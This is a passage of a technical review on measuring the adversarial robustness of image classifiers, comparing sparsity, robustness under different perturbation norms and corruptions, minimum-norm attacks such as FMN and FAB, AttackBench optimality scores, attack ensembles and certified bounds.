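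We can't take that last figure literally, because real harmful perturbations are not scattered at random. Olivier and Raj describe a case in which a perturbation is harmful whenever it raises one particular pixel value, so half of all perturbations are harmful. In half of the random draws, the starting point is already harmful and m is 0. In the other half, the attacker has to reach that one value in the random order, which takes about 1,536 values on average. The sparsity is therefore about 768, far above the adversarially trained network's 277. If the same number of harmful perturbations were scattered at random, the sparsity would be about 1.

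The comparison with adversarial training also needs care because Olivier and Raj compute sparsity only on images where the classifier is vulnerable. For the models that score 0%, that is the whole test set. The adversarially trained network withstands the attack on 47% of images, so its average of 277 covers only the images where the attack succeeded.

This makes sparsity misleading for ranking robust models. A much larger network with 65.8% robust accuracy has a sparsity of only 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first makes a model robust on the images with few harmful perturbations. Those images then drop out of the average, and the harder ones that remain pull it down. This problem doesn't arise among models that all score zero, so the measure seems most useful for comparing them.

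The other weakness is that the sparsity comes out too high when the restricted attack misses a harmful perturbation, because the search then moves on to a larger m. Gradient masking can therefore inflate sparsity, just as it inflates robust accuracy. This is a particular concern for JPEG compression, which rounds away detail and leaves an attack without useful gradients. Olivier and Raj used a smooth approximation of JPEG to avoid this, and they conclude that compression offers some real protection. The RICAP result would also be more convincing if a second kind of attack supported it.

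For a perfectly linear classifier, sparsity would add almost no information beyond distance. Controlling m values would lower the gap by about m times the budget times the mean absolute gradient, so the required m would be roughly proportional to the minimal distance. Real networks are not linear over a range as wide as 8/255, so a network could have a close adversarial example in one rare direction and few others. The published values don't show how often the two measures disagree on standard networks.

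### Three defences that score zero

Three models in Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pool tied at 0.0%, but their Defense Optimality Indexes (DOIs) show that their mean distances are very different.

| Model | Attacks used in training | Score at 8/255 | DOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C14 | L-infinity | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| C15 | L0 (changes to a limited number of pixels) | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| C16 | L0 | 0.0% | 13.5% |

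C16's mean distance is about ten times C14's but only about 15% of the best model's in the pool. The gap between C15 and C16 is much smaller than the gap between either model and C14, but the choice of images can't explain it if the distances for C15 and C16 vary about as much as those for other CIFAR-10 models.

All three are specialised defences, so they are weak evidence of how much ordinary classifiers differ from each other. They do show that models scoring zero at the benchmark budget can differ tenfold in mean distance, and that training against L-infinity attacks doesn't guarantee a larger L-infinity distance than training against something else.

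### Does the difference matter?

These differences don't help against the attacker the benchmark assumes. Someone who may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 will fool a network with a typical distance of 1/255 as reliably as one with a typical distance of 0.5/255. RICAP's higher sparsity doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only one harmful perturbation and can use gradients to find it. The zeros are correct against this attacker, and none of these standard models should be called robust.

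The reply is even stronger for distances far below one step. If two ImageNet networks have typical distances of 0.15/255 and 0.3/255, the smallest perturbation that an 8-bit image can store, 1/255, is more than three times the larger distance. The difference between the networks could matter only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly to them, and such an attacker would have little reason to stop at 0.3/255.

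Small differences matter for research into what makes networks fragile. If a new augmentation method doubles the typical distance, a benchmark that reports 0% before and after will not show the change. Olivier and Raj found that RICAP increased sparsity the most in ordinary training, although an earlier study had found it the worst augmentation to combine with adversarial training. This contrast, which a floor effect would hide, led them to speculate that the two methods interfere with each other and that a better combination may exist.

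The differences between images that the zero hides also carry some information about robust models. An adversarially trained network was more likely to classify an image correctly if the image had higher sparsity on the plain network. Using sparsity alone, Olivier and Raj could predict with 67% precision which images it would classify correctly. Some images therefore seem to be easier to defend than others.

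A partial defence may also be useful in combination with another or against a weaker attacker. Olivier and Raj tested feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, and spatial smoothing, which blurs the image slightly. The sparsities were 60.1 and 77.7 separately and 86.6 together. They argue that such defences might help in practice, where perturbations are harder to craft than on a research dataset. This is plausible for attackers who can't compute gradients or who control only part of the input, but they didn't test such attackers.

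Many people will go on using standard classifiers because robust ones are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found a gap of 8.5 to 20 points between robust and standard ImageNet models with the same architecture. A developer who can't accept that loss still has to choose among standard models, and if two are equally accurate, it is sensible to choose the one with larger distances. Distance should only break ties, though, and a developer who expects deliberate attacks should use a robust model instead. Olivier and Raj themselves recommend keeping robust accuracy as the main measure for strong defences.

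## Do equal L-infinity scores mean equal robustness to other perturbations?

Models with equal L-infinity scores can differ widely in robustness to other perturbations. Two ImageNet models that score within a point of each other under L-infinity attacks are 21 points apart under attacks limited by Euclidean (L2) distance. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity score predicts robustness fairly well under some other norms and hardly at all under others. Its relation to robustness against ordinary damage such as blur and noise depends heavily on which models researchers compare.

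### Three other ways to measure a perturbation

The L-infinity norm looks only at the largest change to any value. The other common norms add the changes up in different ways:

- **L0** counts how many values change, no matter by how much. Some attacks count whole pixels instead.
- **L1** is the sum of the absolute changes.
- **L2** is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

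If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the perturbation has an L1 size of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 and an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Scionis and colleagues list the budgets that researchers usually use for those norms, and both sizes are far above them. The ImageNet figures below assume images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Benchmark budget | Largest L2 size it allows | Customary L2 budget | Largest L1 size it allows | Customary L1 budget |
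| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 96 | 12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 6.1 | 3 | 2,360 | 40 |

A model that withstands L-infinity attacks may still fail against L1 or L2 attacks. The L1 and L2 budgets don't limit the change to each value separately, so the attacker can concentrate the change. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change 25 values by 0.1 each, about three times the L-infinity limit. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

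An L-infinity score guarantees very little about robustness in other norms. No single pixel value can change by more than the perturbation's L1 or L2 size, so a model that is robust on an image at 8/255 is also robust to every perturbation with an L1 or L2 size of up to 8/255, or 0.031. That is a sixteenth of the customary L2 budget of 0.5 and less than a three-hundredth of the customary L1 budget of 12. In the other direction, robustness at an L2 size of 0.5 guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to about 2.3/255, and robustness at an L1 size of 12 only up to 1/255.

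### How a tie under one norm can hide a gap under another

Models with equal L-infinity robustness can differ under other norms because the linear estimate of minimal distance, roughly the logit gap divided by the size of the gradient, measures that size differently for each norm. Under L-infinity, the divisor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under L2, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. Under L1, it is the gradient's largest absolute value, because the best attack concentrates the change on the most influential pixel values.

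Two hypothetical CIFAR-10 classifiers have a logit gap of 2 on the same image. In one, the gap's gradient has magnitude 0.02 for each of the 3,072 input values. In the other, the magnitude is 0.32 for 192 of those values and zero for the rest. The magnitudes add up to 61.44 in both cases.

| Distance to a wrong label | Sensitivity spread evenly | Sensitivity concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity | 8.3/255 | 8.3/255 |
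| L2 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| L1 | 100 | 6.25 |

Both linear classifiers pass at 8/255, but the one with concentrated sensitivity fails at the usual L1 and L2 budgets. L-infinity training mostly rewards making total sensitivity small relative to the gap between class scores, however the network distributes that sensitivity. Real networks aren't linear, so this only roughly explains how classifiers end up with equal L-infinity scores.

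### Two ImageNet models with nearly the same score

The clearest real example of a difference is between two classifiers in Scionis and colleagues' pool, I2 and I1. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, AutoAttack leaves I2 with 46.0% accuracy and I1 with 45.2%, a difference of eight images out of 1,000. At the usual L2 budget, I2 scores 27.5% and I1 scores 6.5%, and at the L1 budget they score 36.0% and 8.6%. A stronger set of attacks lowers both L2 scores by about 2 points, so the L2 gap isn't an artifact of AutoAttack.

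Whether I1 or I2 is more robust by mean distance depends on the norm. I1's mean L-infinity distance is 12% larger than I2's, but I2's mean distance is almost twice I1's under L2 and about three times I1's under L1 and L0.

Training for both models used only L-infinity attacks. I2 comes from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022). The paper uses XCiT, a type of vision transformer, and finds that the usual training recipe for such networks works poorly for adversarial training. Its own recipe drops the heavy data augmentation, raises the attack budget gradually over the first ten passes through the data, and uses ten times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the smallest XCiT tested on ImageNet, these changes raised AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 from 28.70% to 41.78%, mostly because of the lighter augmentation.

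I1 comes from a 2024 paper by Chen and Lee about filtering training data to make adversarial training more efficient. The filtering probably did not cause I1's weakness, because C3, a CIFAR-10 model from the same paper, scores 64.9% under L2 and 10.7% under L1, which is ordinary for a model trained against L-infinity attacks on that dataset.

Architecture is a more likely explanation. Five of the ten ImageNet models, including I2, score between 34.5% and 40.9% under L1, and the other five score between 1.7% and 8.6%. I1 is in the lower-scoring group, although its L-infinity score is 6 points higher than that of any other model in the group.

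In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein found that a small change to a network's first layers, called the stem, can greatly affect its robustness to other perturbations. A patch stem cuts the picture into squares and processes each in a single step, while a convolutional stem uses several small convolutions. With a convolutional stem, all three architectures they tested became much more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, even though the training used only L-infinity attacks. Models with convolutional stems also differed less in L1 and L2 robustness than in their L-infinity scores. Three of the five models in the strong group, I4, I9 and I10, come from this paper.

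The stem can't be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary ResNets also begin with a convolution. I7 and I8, ResNets from a 2020 paper by Salman and colleagues, have the lowest L2 scores of the ten ImageNet models, 1.4% and 2.2%. Yet Debenedetti and colleagues report 34.84% at the same L2 budget for a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained against L2 attacks. So ResNets can learn to resist L2 attacks, but apparently not from L-infinity training. I2 reaches 27.5% without any L2 training, compared with 39.94% for the smallest XCiT when Debenedetti and colleagues trained it against L2 attacks. Finding out which part of the design matters for I1 and I2 would require changing one part at a time.

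### How common are such gaps?

The next table gives AutoAttack scores for five pairs of models that have nearly equal L-infinity scores. Each cell lists the scores in the same order as the models.

| Models | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4, C19 | 67.8%, 67.8% | 70.9%, 71.1% | 10.3%, 11.3% |
| C3, C10 | 57.9%, 57.6% | 64.9%, 65.7% | 10.7%, 5.3% |
| C1, C18 | 51.1%, 51.0% | 58.4%, 59.3% | 16.5%, 4.7% |
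| I3, I9 | 53.9%, 53.8% | 20.3%, 31.6% | 34.5%, 36.1% |
| I2, I1 | 46.0%, 45.2% | 27.5%, 6.5% | 36.0%, 8.6% |

The three CIFAR-10 pairs also have nearly equal L2 scores. C4 and C19 are practically equal under all three norms, while C1's L1 score is more than three times C18's. With 1,000 images, sampling error on these L1 scores is about 2 points either way, which is too small to explain that difference.

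The rank correlations here are based on Scionis and colleagues' AutoAttack scores for models trained only against L-infinity attacks. They exclude C14, which scores zero under all three norms.

| Models | L-infinity and L2 | L-infinity and L1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 on CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 10 on ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.76 |

These samples are small, and the 0.14 in particular could easily be quite different with other models. Comparing rankings can also hide large differences in scores. On ImageNet, I2 and I1 are next to each other, or nearly so, in the L-infinity and L2 rankings of the ten models, so the correlation barely reflects the 21 points between them under L2.

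Differences grow when the pool includes models trained against other attacks. C6 ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by Defense Optimality Index (DOI) under L-infinity, but 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. The fall under L2 is less serious than the ranks suggest, because the models ranked 6th to 16th are all within about 6 points of DOI, and C6 still classifies 64.2% of images correctly at the L2 budget. C6 is weak under L1, where it classifies only 9.1% of images correctly at the budget.

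C10 and C11 come closest to a controlled comparison. Both are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper, but C10 was trained against L-infinity attacks and C11 against L2 attacks.

| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C10 | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| C11 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |

C11 loses 13.5 points on the usual benchmark but gains 11.4 under L2 and almost 38 under L1. This is plausibly because the L2 budget allows both faint changes across the whole image and strong changes in a few places, so the model is trained against both. C11 also scores higher than C9 under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, even though C9 was trained against all three together. But C9 is an older model, so this doesn't show that training against several norms is a bad idea.

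Training against L0 attacks seems to transfer worst. C16 ranks first under L0 and 18th under each of the other norms. Models often specialise in one norm, but some don't. I4, I9 and I10 are in the top four on ImageNet under all four norms, even though they were trained against L-infinity attacks.

A developer who expects an attacker to change a few pixels by a large amount, for example with a sticker or a marker pen, should ask for L0 or L1 results before trusting an L-infinity score. RobustBench doesn't provide those results. In 2021, Croce and colleagues listed these sparse perturbations as a possible future leaderboard, but Scionis and colleagues write in 2026 that available benchmarks still don't cover them.

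### Blur, noise and other ordinary damage

Blur, sensor noise, fog and heavy compression can also degrade photographs without an attacker. Researchers test robustness to these corruptions with datasets such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply many types of corruption at several strengths to the usual test images. The score is the average accuracy across all types and strengths, rather than the accuracy on the worst perturbation within a budget.

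Corruptions such as random noise often change an image much more than an attack does, but they aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. Random noise with a typical change of 10/255 per value has an L2 size of about 2.2 on CIFAR-10, more than four times the usual L2 budget for attacks.

Croce and colleagues tested the models in their library on CIFAR-10-C and found that those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images. Robust models, especially those trained against L2 attacks, were often clearly more accurate on these images than standard models. However, Croce and colleagues note that models with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy too, which could explain part of the correlation. For example, a model that scored 93% on clean images and 80% on corrupted ones would be more accurate on corrupted images than a model that scored 85% and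 73%, but both would keep 86% of their clean accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues removed this effect by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy. Across their 326 ImageNet models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness (p = 0.84), which contradicts an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis on a narrower set of models similar to Liu's, the correlation was 0.65.

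Both results can be right because the relation differs between kinds of model. In the full set, the relation is negative for convolutional networks and positive for transformers, so the two partly cancel. Among convolutional networks, the negative relation appears only in those trained on the standard ImageNet data, not in those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

Each change of training method or architecture in the table raised the average adversarial score under FGSM and PGD, but the effect on corruption robustness varied. The corruption figures are the share of clean accuracy that the models keep on corrupted images.

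| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| A1 training recipe | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Semi-supervised training | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Transformers in place of convolutional networks | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Only the A1 and transformer differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. The A1 result is surprising because the same networks lose almost all their accuracy on corrupted images when the training recipe changes. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training overfits the models to clean photographs, but a drop this large deserves an independent check.

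Inflated adversarial scores may also lower the overall correlation. The study applies A1 and two shorter versions of the recipe to 19 networks each, so as many as 57 of its 326 models may be affected. All three versions combine high adversarial scores with corruption scores of 0.06 or less, and the adversarial scores are almost certainly inflated, because AutoAttack breaks nearly all of these models. Hesse and colleagues report that their statistically significant correlations hold up under AutoAttack, but most of the models score so close to zero there that this is weak reassurance.

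The adversarial training row is the most useful for choosing among robust models. The 11 adversarially trained networks keep about the same share of their accuracy under corruption as their standard counterparts, but their clean accuracy is lower, at 74% compared with 82%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 46% accuracy on corrupted images for the robust networks and 54% for the standard ones. The improvement Croce and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't seem to carry over to ImageNet. RobustBench's leaderboards for common corruptions are a much better guide to blur and noise than its L-infinity ranking.

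## How is a whole margin distribution measured?

Evaluators measure a margin distribution either by repeating a fixed-budget attack at many budgets or by running a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the nearest misclassified version of each image. Both methods overestimate the distances, by an amount that depends on the attack.

### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

The simplest way to draw a robustness curve is to choose a grid of budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attack every image at each one, and plot the share still classified correctly. The evaluator can skip images already misclassified at a smaller budget. Scionis and colleagues drew AutoAttack's curves this way, using ten budgets per model and straight lines between the points.

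A separate search for each image gives a finer result. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, start at a budget of 1/255. They double it when the attack fails and halve it when the attack succeeds, until they have one budget of each kind. Then they keep testing the midpoint. Suppose an attack can break an image at 5.3/255 or more. In units of 1/255, the ten tests go like this:

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |
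| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack succeeds? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The search shows that the image's distance is at most 5.3125/255. The distance could still be 5.25/255 or less, because a better attack might have succeeded at 5.25/255.

The ten tests share an allowance of 2,000 queries. A query is one pass through the model, either forwards to get its output or backwards to get a gradient. A typical attack step needs one of each, so each test gets about 100 steps.

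### Searching for the nearest failure

A minimum-norm attack adjusts the budget as it runs. A single run produces a distance for each image, and these distances give the result at every budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces one such attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which combines ordinary projected gradient steps with a radius that grows and shrinks.

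The attack starts at the original image and tracks the logit gap, which turns negative when the classifier gets the image wrong. Under the L-infinity norm, each round has five steps:

1. Compute the logit gap and its gradient at the current image.
2. Set the radius, using one of the three rules below.
3. Move the pixel values in the direction that lowers the gap fastest.
4. Pull back any value that is further from the original than the radius allows, or outside the valid range.
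5. Make the next move, and the next change of radius, slightly smaller.

The radius depends on what the attack has found so far:

- If it has not found a misclassified image yet, the radius becomes the size of the current perturbation plus the gap divided by the gradient's L1 norm. This is the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary.
- If it has found one before but the current image is classified correctly, the radius grows by a small percentage.
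- If the current image is misclassified, the attack saves it if it is the closest so far. The radius then shrinks by the same small percentage, or to the size of the best perturbation found, whichever is smaller.

For an image with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient L1 norm of 921.6, the linear estimate sets the first radius at 0.55/255. Because the gradient can change along the way, the classifier may still be right after the move, with, for example, a gap of 0.3 and a gradient L1 norm of 600. The attack then adds 0.3 ÷ 600 = 0.0005, or 0.13/255, and the radius becomes 0.68/255.

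If the next move succeeds and the percentage is 5%, the radius shrinks to 0.65/255. Another success shrinks it to 0.61/255. If the classifier then gets the image right again, the radius grows to 0.64/255. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the percentage falls from 5% (or 30%, in another setting) to 0.01%, so the radius settles. Meanwhile, the image moves along the boundary towards points closer to the original.

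On three robust CIFAR-10 models, the FMN attack came within 10% of its final result after 14 to 22 queries. But following the gradient can lead to a nearby misclassified point and miss a closer one in another direction. Evaluators therefore often repeat such attacks from several random starting points.

Croce and Hein's (2020) Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image and jumps to a point on it, chosen partly for its closeness to the original. If the jump produces a misclassified image, the attack moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and tries again. After the last round, it searches the line between the original and the best image found.

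A single run is cheaper than a grid. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at five budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds and FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093. They gave both attacks about the same number of passes per run, but PGD needed five runs. (Skipping images that had already failed would have narrowed the gap.)

### How much the choice of attack matters

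The same experiments show that a weak attack can badly distort a curve. Croce and Hein attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network that labelled 89.2% of clean images correctly. DAA, in the second row, is a variant of PGD.

| Attack | Accuracy at 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 62.6% | 37.3% | 19.0% |
| DAA, 50 restarts | 64.1% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 55.6% | 22.9% | 8.6% |
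| FAB, one run | 56.5% | 23.4% | 7.4% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 55.7% | 21.2% | 5.4% |

These results are historical, and few evaluators would rely on DeepFool today. It was designed for speed and stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, without searching for one closer to the original. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the mean distance it found was 0.032, a third larger than FAB's 0.024.

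An error of this kind distorts a ranking mainly when it differs between models, which it often does. Croce and Hein also tested two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, one adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks and the other against L2 attacks. Under DAA they scored 56.3% and 58.0%, so the L2 network looked slightly better. Under FAB they scored 23.3% and 13.8%, which reversed the order.

No single attack is always best. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.35, DAA left 11.7% accuracy, PGD 13.8% and FAB 23.8%. This is almost the reverse of their order on the standard CIFAR-10 network.

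Newer minimum-norm attacks also give different results. Pintor and colleagues measured the median distance of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, using the same settings for every image. FMN gave 8.7/255, FAB 9.7/255, and the attack by Brendel and colleagues 11.2/255. Even the lowest figure is probably too high, because the network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 44% on the full test set, so its true median distance can't be more than 8/255. When Pintor and colleagues chose the best settings for each image separately, all three attacks gave medians between about 8 and 8.5/255. Much of the difference therefore came from the settings.

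### AttackBench's remedy

If different attacks do best on different images, the obvious solution is to run many of them and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Cinà and colleagues did this with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The pooled distances give the lowest curve those attacks can produce, which is still an upper bound on the true curve.

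They then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to the pooled one:

optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (c × ε₀ − area under the pooled curve)

Here c is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε₀. An attack scores 0 if it finds no adversarial examples up to that budget and 1 if it matches the pool on every image.

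Suppose a model labels three clean images correctly, and the smallest distances any attack finds for them are 2, 4 and 6. The area under the pooled curve is their mean, 4, and ε₀ is 6. One attack finds distances of 3, 4 and 8. Since the area is measured only up to ε₀, the 8 counts as a 6, and the attack's area is 13/3 ≈ 4.33. Its optimality is (6 − 4.33) ÷ (6 − 4), or about 83%.

An attack with a high optimality score can still noticeably overestimate the distances. Suppose a model has perfect clean accuracy, a mean distance of 8/255 and one very robust image at 40/255. Each percentage point of optimality that the attack loses then adds 0.32/255, or 4%, to the measured mean distance.

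The fixed-budget attacks did surprisingly well. The two best L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of APGD, the improved PGD in AutoAttack, combined with the doubling-and-halving search. They scored 97.6% and 97.5%, while DeepFool scored 46.8%. So the choice between the two routes seems to matter less than the quality of the attack.

An attack's score also depends on its implementation. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 97.5% in its original version but 77.5% in the widely used library ART. On ImageNet, the original scored 39.1% and a version from another library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss, while the other library's version used DLR loss. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them, especially where safety or regulation is at stake.

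### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

Running a hundred attacks on every new model is impractical, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small combinations that come close to the pooled curve. Their L-infinity candidates included the minimum-norm attacks FMN and PDPGD, and APGDmin, their own version of APGD, which adjusts its radius much as FMN does. They could also run each attack from several random starting points or target particular wrong classes.

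They built the ensembles on 17 of their 30 models and held back the other 13 for testing. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added either a new attack run or more queries to an existing one, up to 1,000 per run, choosing whichever raised average optimality most per extra query. They saved the ensemble when it reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The table shows how the L-infinity ensembles allocate their queries.

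| Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| APGDmin, cross-entropy loss | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGDmin, DLR loss | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

Across the whole L-infinity curve, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack for 10 of the 13 held-out models. It used three times as many queries as the smallest ensemble, but its mean optimality was only slightly higher, at 99.57% compared with 99.29%.

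At the benchmark's own budget, the largest ensemble was stronger than AutoAttack on one of the 13 classifiers, tied with it on four, and was weaker on the other eight. Robust accuracy averaged 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the ensemble, a difference of two images in 1,000. The largest difference was 0.9 points, on I6.

One reason for the contrast is that Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles for the whole curve, while AutoAttack targets a single budget. The straight lines in AutoAttack's curves may also make it look weaker than it is, because a straight line between two points lies above the true curve wherever that curve flattens out as it falls. This error might account for some of the ensemble's seven wins on CIFAR-10, six of which were by less than 0.4 points of optimality. The two methods are best regarded as about equally strong under L-infinity.

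The main advantage of the ensembles is how much information they give per query. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so the number of queries it uses depends on the model. At the benchmark budget, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the held-out models. When it fails on about half the images, it uses around 5,000. Ten separate runs at budgets spread along the curve would therefore take roughly 50,000 queries per image, compared with 12,000 for the largest ensemble. AutoAttack is still the better choice for someone who needs only the score at 8/255.

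### Why more queries can only lower a curve

An ensemble records the smallest distance it has found for each image and replaces it only if further queries find a smaller one. More queries can therefore lower the measured curve or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The 12,000-query ensemble begins with the full 4,000-query ensemble, so an evaluator can stop early and resume later without wasting any work.

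This lets an evaluator reject a weak defence early. Scionis and colleagues compare C9, which they treat as a new candidate, with C6, which they had measured with the full 12,000 queries. After 4,000 queries, C9's curve was already below C6's at every budget. The remaining 8,000 queries could only have lowered it, so an evaluator could drop C9 after a third of the queries.

The shortcut can only show that a candidate is worse than the old model, because a candidate's curve that is above the old model's after 4,000 queries may still fall below it later. Even when the candidate is worse, as with C9, the comparison shows only that it can't overtake C6's measured curve, which a stronger attack could still lower. That hardly matters here, because the two curves are about 30 points apart at 8/255, but it would matter for two models one point apart.

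The same property gives a rough test of whether an evaluator has used enough queries. If extra queries barely move the curve, the attacks in the ensemble are probably close to the best results they can reach. Under L-infinity, the Defense Optimality Index ranked the models in the same order at all three ensemble sizes.

### When every attack fails together

A curve that has stopped falling may still be far too high, because all the attacks may be failing for the same reason, usually gradient masking. Croce and Hein give an extreme example, a CIFAR-10 network that kept 90.2% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD. When they divided its output scores by a million, its accuracy fell to 2.5% under PGD with a well-chosen step size. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling, because its estimate of distance doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

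Minimum-norm attacks therefore avoid one form of gradient masking, but not all. On a model like the fragile k-winners-take-all network, where FAB broke nothing, a minimum-norm attack would greatly overestimate distances, and the error could affect the whole curve.

Optimality scores compare each attack only with the pool, so if every attack misses the same adversarial examples, all the attacks can still score close to 100%. Pintor and colleagues point out that many attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues build their ensembles only from attacks that need full access to the model and its gradients, and they acknowledge that the results can't be trusted for defences that hide gradients or include steps that have none. They could add gradient-free attacks fairly easily, because their method needs only a distance for each image.

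The far end of the curve, where the budget is largest, provides a partial check on an attack. An attacker with no limit can turn any image into any other, so an attack should succeed on every image if the budget is large enough. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. One library's version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images with no perturbation limit, which suggests a problem with the software or its settings. An attack can pass this check and still overestimate the margins.

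### Proofs from the other side

Certified methods, also called verifiers, can give a lower bound on each distance. *DualApp* (2022) defines the certified lower bound as the largest radius that a verifier can prove safe. If a verifier proves an image safe up to 3/255 and an attack breaks it at 5/255, the true distance is between the two. Doing this for every image gives a certified curve below the true curve and an attack curve above it.

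As with scores at a single budget, the two are often far apart for large networks. Complete verifiers settle every case given enough time, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that in the worst case the time grows exponentially with network size. The alternative, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is to approximate the bounds. This takes less computation, but an approximate verifier may fail to certify an image that is robust.

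On very small networks, researchers can compute exact distances and compare them with the distances that attacks find. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, did this for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven attacks on each image and kept the smallest distance. On average, this distance was between 2.04% and 4.65% too large. The attack distances still predicted the exact ones almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99.

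That is encouraging, because a small, regular error would rarely change the order of two models unless they were already close. But the networks on the leaderboards are far larger, and many have defences that could make attacks fail in less regular ways. The best available check for these networks is to run a different kind of attack and see whether the curve falls.

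## Would another summary number do better?

No summary number is best for every purpose, because each one weights perturbation sizes differently. Robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on a single budget, while the mean distance counts every budget equally, however large. None of the usual summaries shows which images fail. The most useful addition to a benchmark score is probably a list of every image's minimal distance, from which readers could compute any summary they like.

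### The toy models again

The toy models Q and R show how much the summaries can conflict. Q's ten images have distances from 3/255 to 7/255. R has five images at 1/255 and five at 9/255. Distances and areas in the table are in units of 1/255, and DOI stands for Defense Optimality Index.

| Summary | Q | R | Which is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 70% | 50% | Q |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 50% | R |
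| Average of those two scores | 35% | 50% | R |
| Mean distance | 5.4 | 5.0 | Q |
| Median distance | 5.5 | 5.0 | Q |
| Area under the curve from 0 to 8/255 | 5.4 | 4.5 | Q |
| Area under the curve from 4/255 to 8/255 | 1.5 | 2.0 | R |
| DOI in a pool of Q and R | 82% | 76% | Q |

Most of these numbers are averages of the same robustness curve with different weights, which amount to a guess about the attacker's budget. If the budget is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8/255, the expected accuracy is the area under the curve over that range divided by the range's width, which is 67.5% for Q and 56% for R. If the budget is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4/255 to 8/255, the expected accuracy is 37.5% for Q and 50% for R, so R is the better choice.

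### Mean and median distance

The mean distance doesn't require choosing a budget and uses every image, but it counts a gain at a large distance as much as an equal gain at a small one. Toy model S has five images at 7/255 and five at 20/255. If its developer moves the five weaker images from 7/255 to 9/255, the mean rises by 1/255 and the score at 8/255 rises from 50% to 100%. Moving one image from 20/255 to 30/255 instead raises the mean by the same amount but leaves the score at 50%.

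The second improvement may be worthless. CIFAR-10 images attacked at 30/255 can resemble the wrong class, so the model may score higher for keeping a label that no longer fits the image.

The median distance is the perturbation budget at which the model misclassifies half the images. It ignores how large a perturbation the most robust images can withstand, so it can differ noticeably from the mean. For one CIFAR-10 model, Liang and colleagues found a mean of 0.0298 (7.6/255) and a median of 0.0245 (6.2/255) with the FAB attack. For their ImageNet model, the two were equal, at 0.028. Both comparisons use fewer than a hundred images.

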